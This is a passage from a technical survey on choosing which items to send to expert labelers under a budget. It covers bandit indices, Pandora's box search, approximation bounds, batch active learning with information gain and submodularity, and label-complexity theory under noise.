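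When the last round is known, an arm's index falls as the deadline approaches, even if nobody pulls the arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) explains that this is because the number of remaining rounds is part of every arm's state. The index rule is then no longer exactly optimal, but it is still a good approximation and becomes optimal as the horizon grows. Lattimore gives a counterexample to exact optimality with normally distributed rewards and notes that others had long known of some with yes/no rewards. Lattimore also proved that, when rewards accumulate over a fixed number of rounds, an index adapted to the deadline keeps cumulative regret close to the best achievable order.

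### Why one final choice breaks the index

A labeling team's problem differs from Gittins's even more than that of a gambler with a deadline. As the deadline approaches, an arm's adapted index moves toward its observed average. This suits the gambler, who should use the last pull on the arm that looks best because there is no later round in which to use what it reveals. The labeling team should instead use its last label where a verdict could change the final choice.

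Madani and colleagues show with an example that no index, meaning a score computed for each model alone, can always choose the best model to label in this problem. Suppose one label is left, model 1 is untested (Beta(1,1)), and model 2 has the belief Beta(5,3), with a mean of 0.625. The label should go to model 1, because a yes would raise its mean to 0.667 and put it ahead of model 2, whereas neither verdict on model 2 would change which model leads. Now add a third model with the belief Beta(17,9) and a mean of 0.654. A yes would raise either model 1 or model 2 to 0.667, just above model 3, but the chance of a yes is 5/8 for model 2 and only 1/2 for model 1. The label should now go to model 2. The beliefs about models 1 and 2 have not changed, so an index could not have reversed their order.

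A problem whose only reward comes from the final choice violates what Guha and Munagala (2013) call an exchange property in *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*. In the classical problem, a pull gives the same reward whenever it happens, so a gambler can move a rewarding pull earlier without loss. Arguments that index rules are optimal depend on such swaps. When the only reward comes after the last pull, how much a pull contributes depends on the results from the other arms.

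Researchers have tried to adapt the index anyway. Madani and colleagues set the discount factor to $1 - 1/s$ when $s$ pulls remain, so that the expected length of play matches the remaining budget. With 30 coins and 70 flips, this rule collected an average of 59 heads during the learning phase, compared with 54 for Biased-Robin, which stays with a coin until it lands tails. But Biased-Robin made the better final choice, because the Gittins rule explored too little. Goel and colleagues proposed a different index for budgeted learning in 2009, but Guha notes that they reported a bug and that the preprint was then withdrawn in 2016.

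### Pandora's box

An index does give the exact answer in one costly inspection problem, which Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979 as a model of search. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Opening box $i$ costs $c_i$ and reveals its value $v_i$. The values are independent, and the searcher knows the distribution of each. The searcher may stop at any time and keep the value of one opened box. The boxes could be candidate prompts, each of which an expert can fully assess in one paid review.

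The index of a box is the sure reward that would make the searcher indifferent about opening it. It is the number $G_i$ that solves

$$E[\max(v_i - G_i,\, 0)] = c_i.$$

Weitzman's rule is to open the box with the highest index and to stop once the best value found is at least as high as the index of every closed box.

Suppose opening a box costs 0.1. Box X holds 3 with probability 0.1, box Y holds 1 with probability 0.5, and each is otherwise empty. Opening only X gains 0.1 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average and opening only Y gains 0.4, so a searcher who looks one step ahead opens Y first. The rule opens X first, because X has an index of 2, since 0.1 × (3 − 2) = 0.1, and Y has an index of 0.8, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1. If X holds 3 the searcher stops, and otherwise the searcher opens Y, for an expected total of 0.56. Opening Y first gives at most 0.55, because X is still worth opening after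 the searcher finds 1 in Y, whereas finding 3 in X saves the cost of opening Y. The difference is small here, but Scully and Terenin cite cases in which looking one step ahead does worse by an arbitrarily large margin.

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) gives a short argument, due to Kleinberg and colleagues, for Weitzman's rule. An investor pays to open each box in return for any value above the box's index, which is a fair trade by the definition of the index. The searcher can then open boxes for free, but each box's value is capped at its index, so the searcher cannot expect more than the average of the largest capped value. In the example, X is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and Y is worth 0.8 with probability 0.5, so the limit is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is exactly what the rule achieves.

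The rule also extends to inspection in stages, such as a cheap screening followed by a full expert review. Each box then has an index at every stage, and the searcher always continues with the box that has the highest index. But the searcher must finish inspecting a box before keeping it, whereas labeling teams can usually adopt a prompt that nobody has reviewed.

With that freedom, a searcher in the example who opens X and, if it is empty, takes Y unopened saves the second fee and expects 0.65 instead of 0.56. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) explains that the best order for two boxes can then depend on what a third one contains, so ranking rules are no longer optimal. The better of two simple policies, following Weitzman's rule or taking, unopened, the box with the highest average value, still secures at least half the optimal payoff. According to *Recent Developments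 in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, but an efficient method can come as close to it as the user wishes.

Weitzman's searcher also has no fixed budget. The searcher pays for each inspection and continues as long as the next one is worth its price. A team with exactly 200 labels has to weigh its decisions together, because each label used on one item leaves one fewer for the rest.

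### What the hardness results cover

Madani and colleagues proved in 2004 that choosing one option under a fixed learning budget is NP-hard when tests of different options can have different costs. This means that a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof uses options that are either perfect or useless, so the task resembles packing a knapsack with the most valuable items that fit. Suppose a team has $100 and three prompts. The first prompt has a 30% chance of being perfect and costs $60 to review. The other two each have a 20% chance and cost $50 to review. The $60 review gives the highest chance of finding a perfect prompt per dollar, but the remaining $40 is too little for another review. If the first prompt turns out to be useless, the team has to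 pick one of the others unread, so its overall chance of success is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44. If the team instead reviews the two $50 prompts and picks the first one unread when both are useless, its chance is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.30 = 0.55. In general, finding the best combination of reviews is as hard as the knapsack problem.

The theorem does not cover options that all cost the same to test. Madani and colleagues left that case open, and it apparently still is. Writing 22 years later, Guha refers to it as the case they left open and knows of no exact algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the combined size of the separate arms' state spaces. A related problem is hard even when costs are equal. Guha and Munagala point out that it is NP-hard to choose a fixed number of options to test at once when the payoff is the best value observed.

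The theorem also concerns the choice of a single option. For the task of labeling many items correctly, Chen and colleagues base their argument on the size of the state space. That size makes the obvious calculation infeasible, but it doesn't rule out a more efficient one.

### Approximation by relaxing the budget

If the team can't compute the exact plan, it might settle for one that provably achieves a fixed share of the best plan's value. The methods with such guarantees start from an easier problem, called a relaxation, in which the limits must hold only on average.

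In the real problem, the team picks one candidate and uses at most $T$ labels, whatever the verdicts are. In the relaxed problem, each candidate has its own plan for when to buy another label, recommend the candidate or drop it. On average, the plans together must recommend at most one candidate and use at most $T$ labels. Every real policy meets both conditions, so the best relaxed value is at least as high as the best real one.

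In the earlier example of 400 prompts and 200 judgments, the best real policy succeeds with probability 0.40. The relaxed value is just over 0.50, because reading 200 prompts turns up 0.5 perfect prompts on average. When two turn up, the relaxed value includes both, although the team can use only one.

The relaxed problem is much easier because the candidates affect one another only through the two averages. Once each recommendation carries a penalty $\eta$ and each label a penalty $\lambda$, the team can work backwards through each candidate's counts separately. At each point it chooses the best of three options: drop the candidate for a value of 0, recommend it for its posterior mean minus $\eta$, or get another label at a penalty of $\lambda$. A linear program, a standard method for maximizing a total under simple limits, finds the right penalties and plans. With a budget of 20 labels,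 one candidate has 231 possible pairs of counts, so ten candidates have 2,310. The exact calculation for ten candidates would have 69 billion tables at its last stage, the same number as for the ten items above.

The private plans may still overrun the budget or recommend two candidates, so a final step has to turn them into a policy the team can follow. Guha and Munagala balanced a single price across the candidates and ran the plans one after another until one made a recommendation. Their policy achieves at least 1/3 of the best policy's value.

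Guha has since shown that this method can achieve as little as 1/3 of the best plan's value. In a version of the example with 100 candidates and 100 labels, one label reveals a candidate's quality exactly. Each candidate has a 0.02% chance of being perfect and otherwise has a quality of about 0.0099. Labeling all of them and choosing the best gives an expected quality of 0.0295. At the balanced price, however, every private plan recommends its candidate without labeling it, so the method buys no labels and takes the first candidate, whose expected quality is 0.0101.

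Guha's repair replaces the plans with ones that satisfy the relaxed limits, merged into a single condition that the average number of recommendations plus the average share of the budget used may not exceed 2. It also changes the order, running the plans by value per unit of that combined allowance. If the labels run out in the middle of a plan, the team takes the candidate under review. This policy achieves at least $(1 - e^{-2})/2$, or about 0.43, of the best policy's value for any set of independent candidates whose labels all cost the same.

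A stronger guarantee of about 0.63, or $1 - 1/e$, holds when the budget is large enough that $T$ times the relaxed value is much larger than $\log(n/\text{relaxed value})$, where $n$ is the number of candidates. Labels on the same candidate must also be interchangeable observations between 0 and 1. Guha shows that under these conditions, each private plan can be cut off after a limited number of labels with very little loss. A coin toss replaces the rest of the plan and keeps the probability of recommending the candidate the same. Short plans rarely run past the end of a large budget, so the main remaining loss comes from the rule that the team may pick only one candidate.

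In this regime, no policy can guarantee more than 0.63 of the relaxed value. With one label for each of the 400 prompts, for example, the relaxed value is 1, but even the optimal policy succeeds only 63% of the time. The relaxation also gives an upper bound on what further labels could add, which helps in deciding when to stop.

These guarantees are weak for ordinary model comparisons. Suppose a team is choosing among five models with flat priors. The best of the five has an expected yes rate of 5/6, so no policy can do better than 0.83. The 43% bound therefore guarantees only 0.36, which is less than the 0.50 expected from picking a model at random without buying any labels. The 0.63 guarantee does not help with a budget of 200, because the plans in its proof need an allowance of nearly 700 labels each before the bound rises above zero. The guarantees are informative when good candidates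 are rare, as with the 400 prompts, where a random pick almost always fails. Like the standard bandit theory, they do not cover grading several models on the same questions.

Simple rules can come much closer to the optimum than these worst-case factors suggest. Madani and colleagues found the optimum by exhaustive search for 10 coins with identical priors and budgets of up to 10 flips. Biased-Robin and a rule that chooses each flip as though all the remaining flips had to go to one coin both came very close to it. But they found no guarantee for Biased-Robin, and they proved that the regret from flipping the coins in rotation can be any number of times larger than the optimum's. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead has the same weakness, however large that number is.

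## How should a batch of items be chosen all at once?

Under the plans in the previous section, a team chooses each item to label after seeing the verdict on the one before. In medicine, as *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) describes, the team would commission a specialist to label one MRI scan, wait while the model retrains, and then commission another specialist for the next scan. A team usually sends experts a batch instead, so it has to choose all the items before seeing any verdicts.

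### Why the most uncertain items make a bad batch

Suppose a team wants a classifier to judge 40 answers to chemistry questions. Twenty of them leave out a safety warning, and the team thinks experts are equally likely to accept or reject these. The other twenty use an outdated name for a compound, and the team is 80% sure experts will accept them. For simplicity, assume experts treat all answers of one kind alike, so a single label tells the team how experts would judge all twenty.

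With no labels, the team expects to judge 26 answers correctly, 10 without the warning and 16 with it. The ten answers it is least sure about all lack the warning. If an expert labels those ten, the first label settles the verdict for that whole group and the other nine add no information, so the team expects 20 + 16 = 36 correct verdicts. Ten answers drawn at random would almost certainly include both kinds and give 40. Two labels, one for each kind, would also give 40.

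Kirsch and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, put three copies of each image in the pool, and added noise so that the copies differed slightly. A classifier trained on the ten highest-scoring images from each round did worse than one trained on randomly chosen images.

### Expected information gain

The team therefore needs a score for the whole batch. The usual one comes from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics that chooses experiments by how much they should reveal. Lindley introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Let $\theta$ be whatever the team wants to learn, $\xi$ the set of items it sends out, and $y$ the labels that come back. The expected information gain is

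$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = H[p(\theta)] - E_{y}\big[H[p(\theta \mid y,\xi)]\big],$$

where $H[p] = -\sum p \log_2 p$ is the entropy of a distribution, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has 0. In the earlier release example, the developer believed that a model was safe with probability 0.7, which is an entropy of 0.88 bits. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would reduce it by 0.46 bits on average.

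The same quantity equals the entropy of the labels minus the average entropy they would still have if $\theta$ were known. This form separates uncertainty about the classifier from disagreement among experts. Suppose a classifier gives two answers a 50% chance of being acceptable, so a rule based only on uncertainty would rank them equally. For one answer, every version of the classifier that fits the data so far predicts 50%, because experts are split over it. A label there yields no information about the classifier. For the other, half the versions predict 99% and half predict 1%, so a label yields 0.92 bits.

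To choose a batch, the team has to compute how much information its labels provide jointly. Two answers without the safety warning score 1 bit each, but labeling both still provides only 1 bit. Labeling one answer of each kind provides 1 + 0.72 = 1.72 bits. Adding the separate scores would wrongly rank the two near-copies first, with 2 bits.

This computation is the main practical obstacle. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues explain in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) that computing the gain usually requires nesting one estimate inside another, which is slow. A single yes/no label avoids the problem because it has only two possible outcomes, but a batch of 20 has more than a million. They also warn that the score depends on the accuracy of the model behind it, and that a simple heuristic can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

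### The most informative label can be worthless

Lindley intended the measure for experiments that aim "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A labeling team usually has a decision to make, and that aim can conflict with gaining knowledge.

Suppose a developer thinks that a model is safe with probability 0.2, has flaw A with probability 0.4 and has flaw B with probability 0.4. As before, a release gains $100,000 if the model is safe and loses $300,000 if it is not. An infallible expert will answer one question. "Does it have flaw A?" yields 0.97 bits and "Is it safe?" yields 0.72 bits, so a developer who wants the most information asks about flaw A. If the expert rules out flaw A, the probability that the model is safe rises only to 1/3, far below the 0.75 needed for a release. The developer therefore holds the model back whatever the answer, and the question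 is worth nothing. Asking whether the model is safe leads to a release 20% of the time and is worth $20,000.

Rainforth and colleagues point out that a team can define the information gain for almost any quantity of interest. If the developer measures information about safety alone, the score for the question about flaw A drops to 0.17 bits, and the useful question ranks first. The useless question still has a positive score, however, so the developer can't use the score to decide when to stop paying.

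In *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), Bernardo showed that maximizing information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. In that case, the decision is to assign a probability to each possibility, and the payoff is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true one. Information gain is therefore the expected value of sample information (EVSI) for a team whose product is a probability forecast scored this way. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) starts from Bernardo's result.

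Many classifiers are trained on exactly this logarithmic payoff, so information is a natural measure when the labels will train one. Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, derive from decision theory that if the next label is the last one, the team should choose the item whose label gives the most information, on average, about the labels of the items the classifier will have to judge. Information about the classifier's internal parameters is the wrong target, because a label that settles a rule affecting one of the next 100,000 answers would score as well as one that settles a rule affecting half of them.

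### Greedy selection and diminishing returns

Even with a good score, a team can't compare all possible batches, because there are more than $10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 items out of 1,000. Greedy selection picks the item with the highest score, then repeatedly adds the item that raises the batch's score the most until the batch is full. In this example, that takes fewer than 20,000 evaluations.

Greedy selection works well when returns diminish. A function $f$ that gives each set of items a value is submodular if, for any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any item $e$ outside $B$,

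$$f(A \cup \{e\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{e\}) - f(B).$$

An item adds at least as much to a small batch as to a larger batch that contains the small one. Near-copies, for example, add less after the first. If the experts in the chemistry example were right only 90% of the time, labeling one answer without the warning would yield 0.53 bits, and labeling another such answer would add 0.21 bits.

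In 1978, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if $f$ is submodular, starts at zero and never decreases when an item is added, greedy selection achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Let $f^*$ be the value of the best batch of $k$ items, and let $A$ be the set of items the greedy method has chosen so far. Adding the whole best batch to $A$ would raise the value to at least $f^*$. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of those items to $A$ separately must sum to at least $f^* - f(A)$. At least one of them therefore gains $(f^* - f(A))/k$ or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. Each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap, so after $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k f^*$, which is below $f^*/e$.

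The greedy method does not always choose the best batch. Suppose six points in a grading guide are unclear. Labeling answer X would settle points 2 to 5, labeling Y would settle points 1 to 3, and labeling Z would settle points 4 to 6. With two labels, the greedy method picks X first because it settles the most points, and then Y or Z adds only one more, for a total of five. Labeling Y and Z would settle all six.

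Kirsch and colleagues proved that the information in a batch is submodular if the labels are independent given the classifier's parameters. The number of correct verdicts is not submodular, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to it. In the earlier example from Chen and colleagues, returns increased, because one more label on item C was worth nothing but two were worth 1/16.

Diminishing returns also make greedy selection fast. An item's gain cannot rise after a pick, so its old gain is an upper bound on its new one. Suppose the two best remaining items had gains of 0.70 and 0.60 before the last pick. If the first item's recomputed gain is 0.65, the team can choose it without checking the other 998, since none of them can exceed 0.60. This method, called lazy evaluation, selects the same items as recomputing every gain. Golovin and Krause (2010) report in *Adaptive Submodularity* that it ran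 roughly 4 to 40 times faster on two sensor-selection problems.

### When verdicts arrive between choices

Golovin and Krause extended the guarantee to policies that see each result before choosing the next item. Let $\psi$ be the labels seen so far and $\Delta(e \mid \psi)$ the expected gain from labeling item $e$ next. They require two conditions:

- The expected gain is never negative, whatever the team has seen: $\Delta(e \mid \psi) \geq 0$.
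- Further labels never raise it. If $\psi'$ contains all the labels in $\psi$ and possibly more, then $\Delta(e \mid \psi) \geq \Delta(e \mid \psi')$.

A function with the second property is called adaptive submodular. If both conditions hold, a policy that always buys the label with the highest expected gain achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive policy achieves with the same number of labels. With twice as many labels, it achieves at least 86% of what the best policy achieves with the original number.

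Both conditions depend on the prior, and the guarantee weakens when the prior is wrong. If errors in the prior distort the estimated gains by a factor of up to $\alpha$, the guaranteed share drops to $1 - e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is 39% for a factor of 2. The framework also does not cover problems in which choosing an item changes the facts the team is trying to learn.

The strictest requirement, adaptive submodularity, is that returns diminish after every possible sequence of labels. For a batch, they only need to diminish on average. Suppose a team is 90% sure that experts accept a certain kind of answer, and each expert is right 90% of the time. The first label yields 0.21 bits of information on average. If the expert rejects the answer, the team's belief falls to 50%, and the next label yields 0.53 bits on average. The expected gain has risen, so information gain with noisy labels is not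 adaptive submodular.

### How badly information gain can fail

The loss can be very large when labels are useful only in combination. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example that is easy to adapt to annotation. A system has a fault in one of 1,024 components, all equally likely. Ten quick questions each ask for one binary digit of the faulty component's number. With probability 1/2, the annotator has read the answer sheet upside down and swapped every yes and no in those answers. An eleventh quick question reveals whether this happened. There are also slow questions, such as "Is it component 17?", which the swap does not affect.

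Eleven quick questions always find the fault. But until the team knows about the swap, each digit is worthless, because either answer is equally likely whichever component is faulty. The question about the swap also reveals nothing about the component on its own. For a policy that selects one question at a time to maximize information about the faulty component, the expected gain is zero for all eleven quick questions and about 0.01 bits for a slow one. The policy therefore selects slow questions about each component in turn and needs about 512 on average. A policy that maximizes decision value one step ahead does just as badly.

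Golovin and colleagues fixed this problem with a surrogate objective, which replaces information with a quantity that does have diminishing returns. The policy lists every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, here every combination of a component and a swapped or unswapped sheet. It then draws an edge between any two hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights the edge by the product of their probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the policy selects the question that is expected to cut the most weight. In the example, any quick question cuts three quarters of the weight at once and a slow one cuts less than 1%, so the policy finds the fault in eleven questions.

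They proved that this policy, called EC², costs at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as much as the best policy, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of any hypothesis. That bound is about 16 in the example, much weaker than the policy's actual performance. The guarantee covers the expected cost of reaching the decision that all the tests together would support, so it doesn't directly apply to a team with a fixed budget of 200 labels.

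With realistic noise, the list of hypotheses can become too long to store, so the paper proposes EffECXtive, an approximation that takes less computation. The simulations tested how well each method found which of four economic theories described a person's choices between gambles. EffECXtive beat information gain, which beat random questions, while uncertainty sampling and one-step decision value did worse than random. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) later adapted the edge-cutting idea to choosing batches for neural networks.

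### What a batch loses

A team that sends items to experts in a single batch can't use the early labels to choose the later items. How much this matters depends on the problem. Suppose a trusted score ranks 1,000 answers by quality, and experts accept every answer above some unknown point in the ranking. If the team requests one label at a time, always for the answer halfway through the remaining range, it finds the point with ten labels. If it sends ten evenly spaced answers in a single batch, about 91 possible points remain. Two batches of five, with the second spaced evenly across the range left by the first, leave about 28, so even one pause to read the results helps a lot.

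Losses in ordinary classification have been smaller. On the original handwritten digits, Kirsch and colleagues chose batches of ten by joint information and did almost as well as when they chose one item at a time. Joint selection needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, while choosing the ten items with the highest individual scores needed 250. With batches of 40, accuracy fell only a little under joint selection but a lot under individual scoring.

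Joint information becomes too slow to compute for larger batches, and in Hu and Mussmann's tests the method timed out at a batch size of 20. Their alternative imitates one-at-a-time labeling. After choosing an item, it draws a made-up verdict from the classifier's own predictions, updates the classifier as if the verdict were real, and chooses the next item. It does this in parallel with ten sets of made-up verdicts and chooses each item by its total score across them. When the batch is full, the experts' verdicts replace the made-up ones.

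Hu and Mussmann tested the method on 11 datasets, three of them text, with small classifiers on top of fixed features from pretrained models. In a comparison with simpler rules, it was best or statistically tied for best in 88% of cases. The old, simple rule of labeling the items with the least confident predictions came fairly close at 71%, even though it ignores redundancy. Random selection reached 36%. In a further test, batches of 20 mostly matched labeling one item at a time.

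### Tests on language models

Recent work has applied greedy information gain to the training data of language models. Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2025), in *FisherSFT*, choose sentences for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular domain. They represent each word in its context by a vector $x$ from the model's last layers, and pick the sentence that most increases

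$$\log\det\Big(I + \sum x x^{\top}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all words in the chosen sentences. The determinant measures how widely the vectors spread in different directions. With vectors of length 1, the first one adds 0.69 to the score. An identical one then adds 0.41, but one at right angles adds another 0.69. The function is submodular, so the method can use lazy evaluation.

This formula contains no labels, so the method would pick the same sentences whether it chose them all at once or waited for verdicts between picks. This is possible because the method treats the language model as a linear model on fixed vectors, which is a strong simplification. In experiments with GPT models, Deb and colleagues found that it gave lower prediction errors than other selection methods. *SPICE* (2026), which also selects greedily but accounts for conflicts between training examples, used 10%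 of a dataset to match the accuracy of training on all of it. Both methods chose among examples that already existed, so they saved training time rather than expert time.

A test on buying new labels gave a less encouraging result. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models on pairs of answers in which a judge had marked the better one. The models wrote new answers throughout training, and at each step the researchers chose which pairs to send to the judge, either at random or by an active method. The active method picked the prompts on which the model's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in the reward the model implicitly assigns to the two answers. It gave no consistent improvement over random selection on harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction-following, and each round took about 20 times as long.

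Active selection did help in one case, when the researchers trained a small model, Gemma-2B, to be harmless. Some runs with randomly chosen pairs collapsed, and scores on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average under two of the judges. With active selection, the scores barely changed. The effect was much smaller for the other models.

Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the model's own fresh answers are already varied and informative. Their experiments don't settle the question for batches, though. They tested only one method, which doesn't seek diversity and can choose near-copies because it scores prompts and pairs separately. No model had more than 7 billion parameters. The judges were also automated, which makes a twentyfold increase in selection time look expensive. A team that pays experts by the hour could afford the extra computing, but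 it would still need evidence that the chosen pairs improve the model more than random ones.

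## How many labels can careful selection save?

Oh and colleagues found random selection hard to beat, but binary search located the experts' cutoff among 1,000 ranked answers with ten labels. Learning theorists have spent decades working out which problems allow savings that large.

The team first fixes a class of classifiers, such as all possible cutoffs on a quality score. The best classifier in the class has an error rate of $\eta$, the share of items on which it disagrees with the experts. A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a classifier with an error rate of at most $\eta + \varepsilon$. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, measures savings by comparing the label complexity of passive learning, which labels randomly drawn items, with that of active learning, which picks each item based on the labels so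 far.

The count also depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure is the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of items that the classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For cutoffs, $d = 1$ because no cutoff can accept the lower-scoring of two answers and reject the higher-scoring one.

### Ten labels or a thousand

Suppose experts follow a cutoff exactly, so $\eta = 0$, and the team wants to misjudge at most 0.1% of future answers. If it labels 1,000 random answers, the highest-scoring rejected answer and the lowest-scoring accepted one will each lie about 0.1% of the distribution from the true cutoff. The gap between them holds about 0.2% of answers, so a cutoff in the middle misjudges at most about 0.1%. Binary search halves the gap with each label, so ten labels shrink it to 1/1,024 of the distribution.

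To reach an error rate of $\varepsilon$, random labeling here needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels, while binary search needs $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$. To misjudge only one answer in a million, the team would need about a million random labels or 20 chosen ones.

### What noise does to binary search

Binary search depends on every label being right. If each expert errs 10% of the time, ten labels are all correct with probability 0.35, and one wrong label early in the search permanently sends it into the wrong half. The team can reduce this risk by asking five experts at each step and taking the majority label. This takes 50 labels, still far fewer than random labeling needs, and succeeds about 92% of the time.

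The repair works because the errors are independent and every item has a clear majority. Learning theorists call the second condition Massart noise, meaning that the share of experts who say yes to an item is always at least some fixed distance from 1/2. In practice, experts are usually split almost evenly on items near the cutoff. Perhaps 51% would accept an answer just above it and 49% would accept one just below it. The team would need almost 6,800 readings of the first answer to see a majority for yes with 95% probability. Binary search quickly narrows in on such answers, so the items that would be most informative without noise have the least reliable labels.

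Noise also increases the number of labels that random labeling needs. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) settled by how much in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*. Their noise condition allows experts to split evenly on some items, as long as such items are rare. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets how rare. Random labeling then needs on the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ labels. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the factor $1/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ is close to 100 when $\alpha$ is near 1, 1,000 at $\alpha = 0.5$, and close to 10,000 when $\alpha$ is near 0.

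Repeated readings don't help when the best classifier is wrong about some items. Suppose 5% of answers are in a format that experts always reject, however well the answer scores. If binary search picks one of these with a score above the true cutoff, every expert will reject it, and the search will discard the range that contains the cutoff. Price and Zhou (2023), in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning*, note that a predictable method is especially vulnerable because the errors could fall on exactly the items it will pick. Their algorithm therefore draws each item at random from a set of informative ones. When a classifier mispredicts a label, the algorithm cuts that classifier's weight by about 18% instead of eliminating it.

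This kind of mismatch can increase the number of labels needed even when every item has a single right verdict and experts always give it. For items chosen at random, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect depends on the class of classifiers. When two classifiers in the class can disagree on infinitely many items, as two cutoffs can, the number of labels still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. When they can disagree on at most $K$ items, it grows roughly as $K^{1/3}/\varepsilon$ for a fixed $d$, and the method that achieves this rate partly memorizes the verdicts it has bought.

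### Labeling only where plausible classifiers disagree

Binary search works only for problems with a single ordered cutoff. A more general method, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner published in 1994, keeps every classifier that fits the labels so far and goes through the unlabeled items in random order:

1. If all the surviving classifiers give an item the same verdict, accept that verdict without buying a label.
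2. Otherwise, buy the label.
3. Discard every classifier that the new label contradicts, and move to the next item.

For the cutoff problem, this method requests a label only when an answer's score falls inside the current gap. This happens with probability about $2/i$ for the $i$th answer, so going through 1,000 answers takes about 14 labels on average and gives the same result as labeling all 1,000. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes this method as the least one could expect of an active method, since it never requests a label it could infer but doesn't look for informative items.

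When labels are noisy, one contradicting label isn't enough to discard a classifier. The first version of the method to handle noise was A² (for "agnostic active"), by Nina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford. It estimates error rates from labels in the region of disagreement and drops a classifier only when its error rate is clearly worse than another's. *Activized Learning* (2011) credits A² with the first real progress on noisy problems, in special cases such as cutoffs. For cutoffs, Price and Zhou report that A² still needs only a logarithmic number of labels as long as $\varepsilon > 16\eta$. If the best cutoff is wrong on 1% of answers, this result applies only if the team will accept an error rate above 17%.

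How much these methods save depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks as the surviving classifiers get better. The disagreement coefficient measures this. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines it as

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \sup_{r > \varepsilon} \frac{P\big(\text{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big)}{r}.$$

Here $h^*$ is the best classifier, $B(h^*, r)$ is the set of classifiers that differ from it on at most a share $r$ of items, and DIS is the set of items on which those classifiers do not all agree. For cutoffs, the classifiers within $r$ of the best one disagree only in a band of width $r$ on either side of it, so $\theta = 2$.

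The coefficient can also be very large. Suppose answers cover 1,000 equally common topics, and the model is either reliable everywhere or wrong on exactly one topic. The classifier that accepts everything disagrees with each alternative on only 0.1% of items, but it disagrees with at least one alternative on every item, so $\theta = 1{,}000$. Selection then saves little. A team that reads one answer per topic must read 950 to have a 95% chance of finding a bad topic. Random labeling needs about 3,000 because it often repeats topics the team has already checked. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of topics, and no better method would change that.

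A related measure, the star number, measures this obstacle directly. It is the size of the largest set of items where some classifier has, for each item, a rival that disagrees with it on that item and no other in the set. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) finds that in noiseless problems, active learning clearly improves on random labeling when the star number is much smaller than $d/\varepsilon$. For the topics, the star number is 1,000, the same as $d/\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so this condition isn't met.

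### The cost of an imperfect classifier

When even the best classifier makes errors, any method needs at least on the order of $d\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Price and Zhou trace this bound to work by Matti Kääriäinen and by Beygelzimer and colleagues.

Suppose classifier F has an error rate of 10% and classifier G has an error rate of 11%. They disagree only where exactly one is wrong, which is at most 21% of items. If they disagree on the full 21%, F is right on 11/21 of the disputed items, or 52.4%. To pick F with 95% probability, the team needs about 1,200 labels on disputed items. If it draws items at random, only 21% will be disputed, so it needs about 5,700 labels. If the error rates were 1% and 1.1%, the team would still need about 1,200 disputed items, but would have to label about 57,000 random items to get them.

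More generally, two classifiers with error rates near $\eta$ disagree on at most about $2\eta$ of items, and on those the better one beats a coin toss by about $\varepsilon/(4\eta)$. Detecting an edge of that size takes a number of labels proportional to $\eta^2/\varepsilon^2$. Random labeling needs a number proportional to $\eta/\varepsilon^2$, because only a share $2\eta$ of its labels fall on items where the classifiers disagree, and the rest don't help choose between them. Selection therefore reduces the number of labels needed to a fraction proportional to $\eta$.

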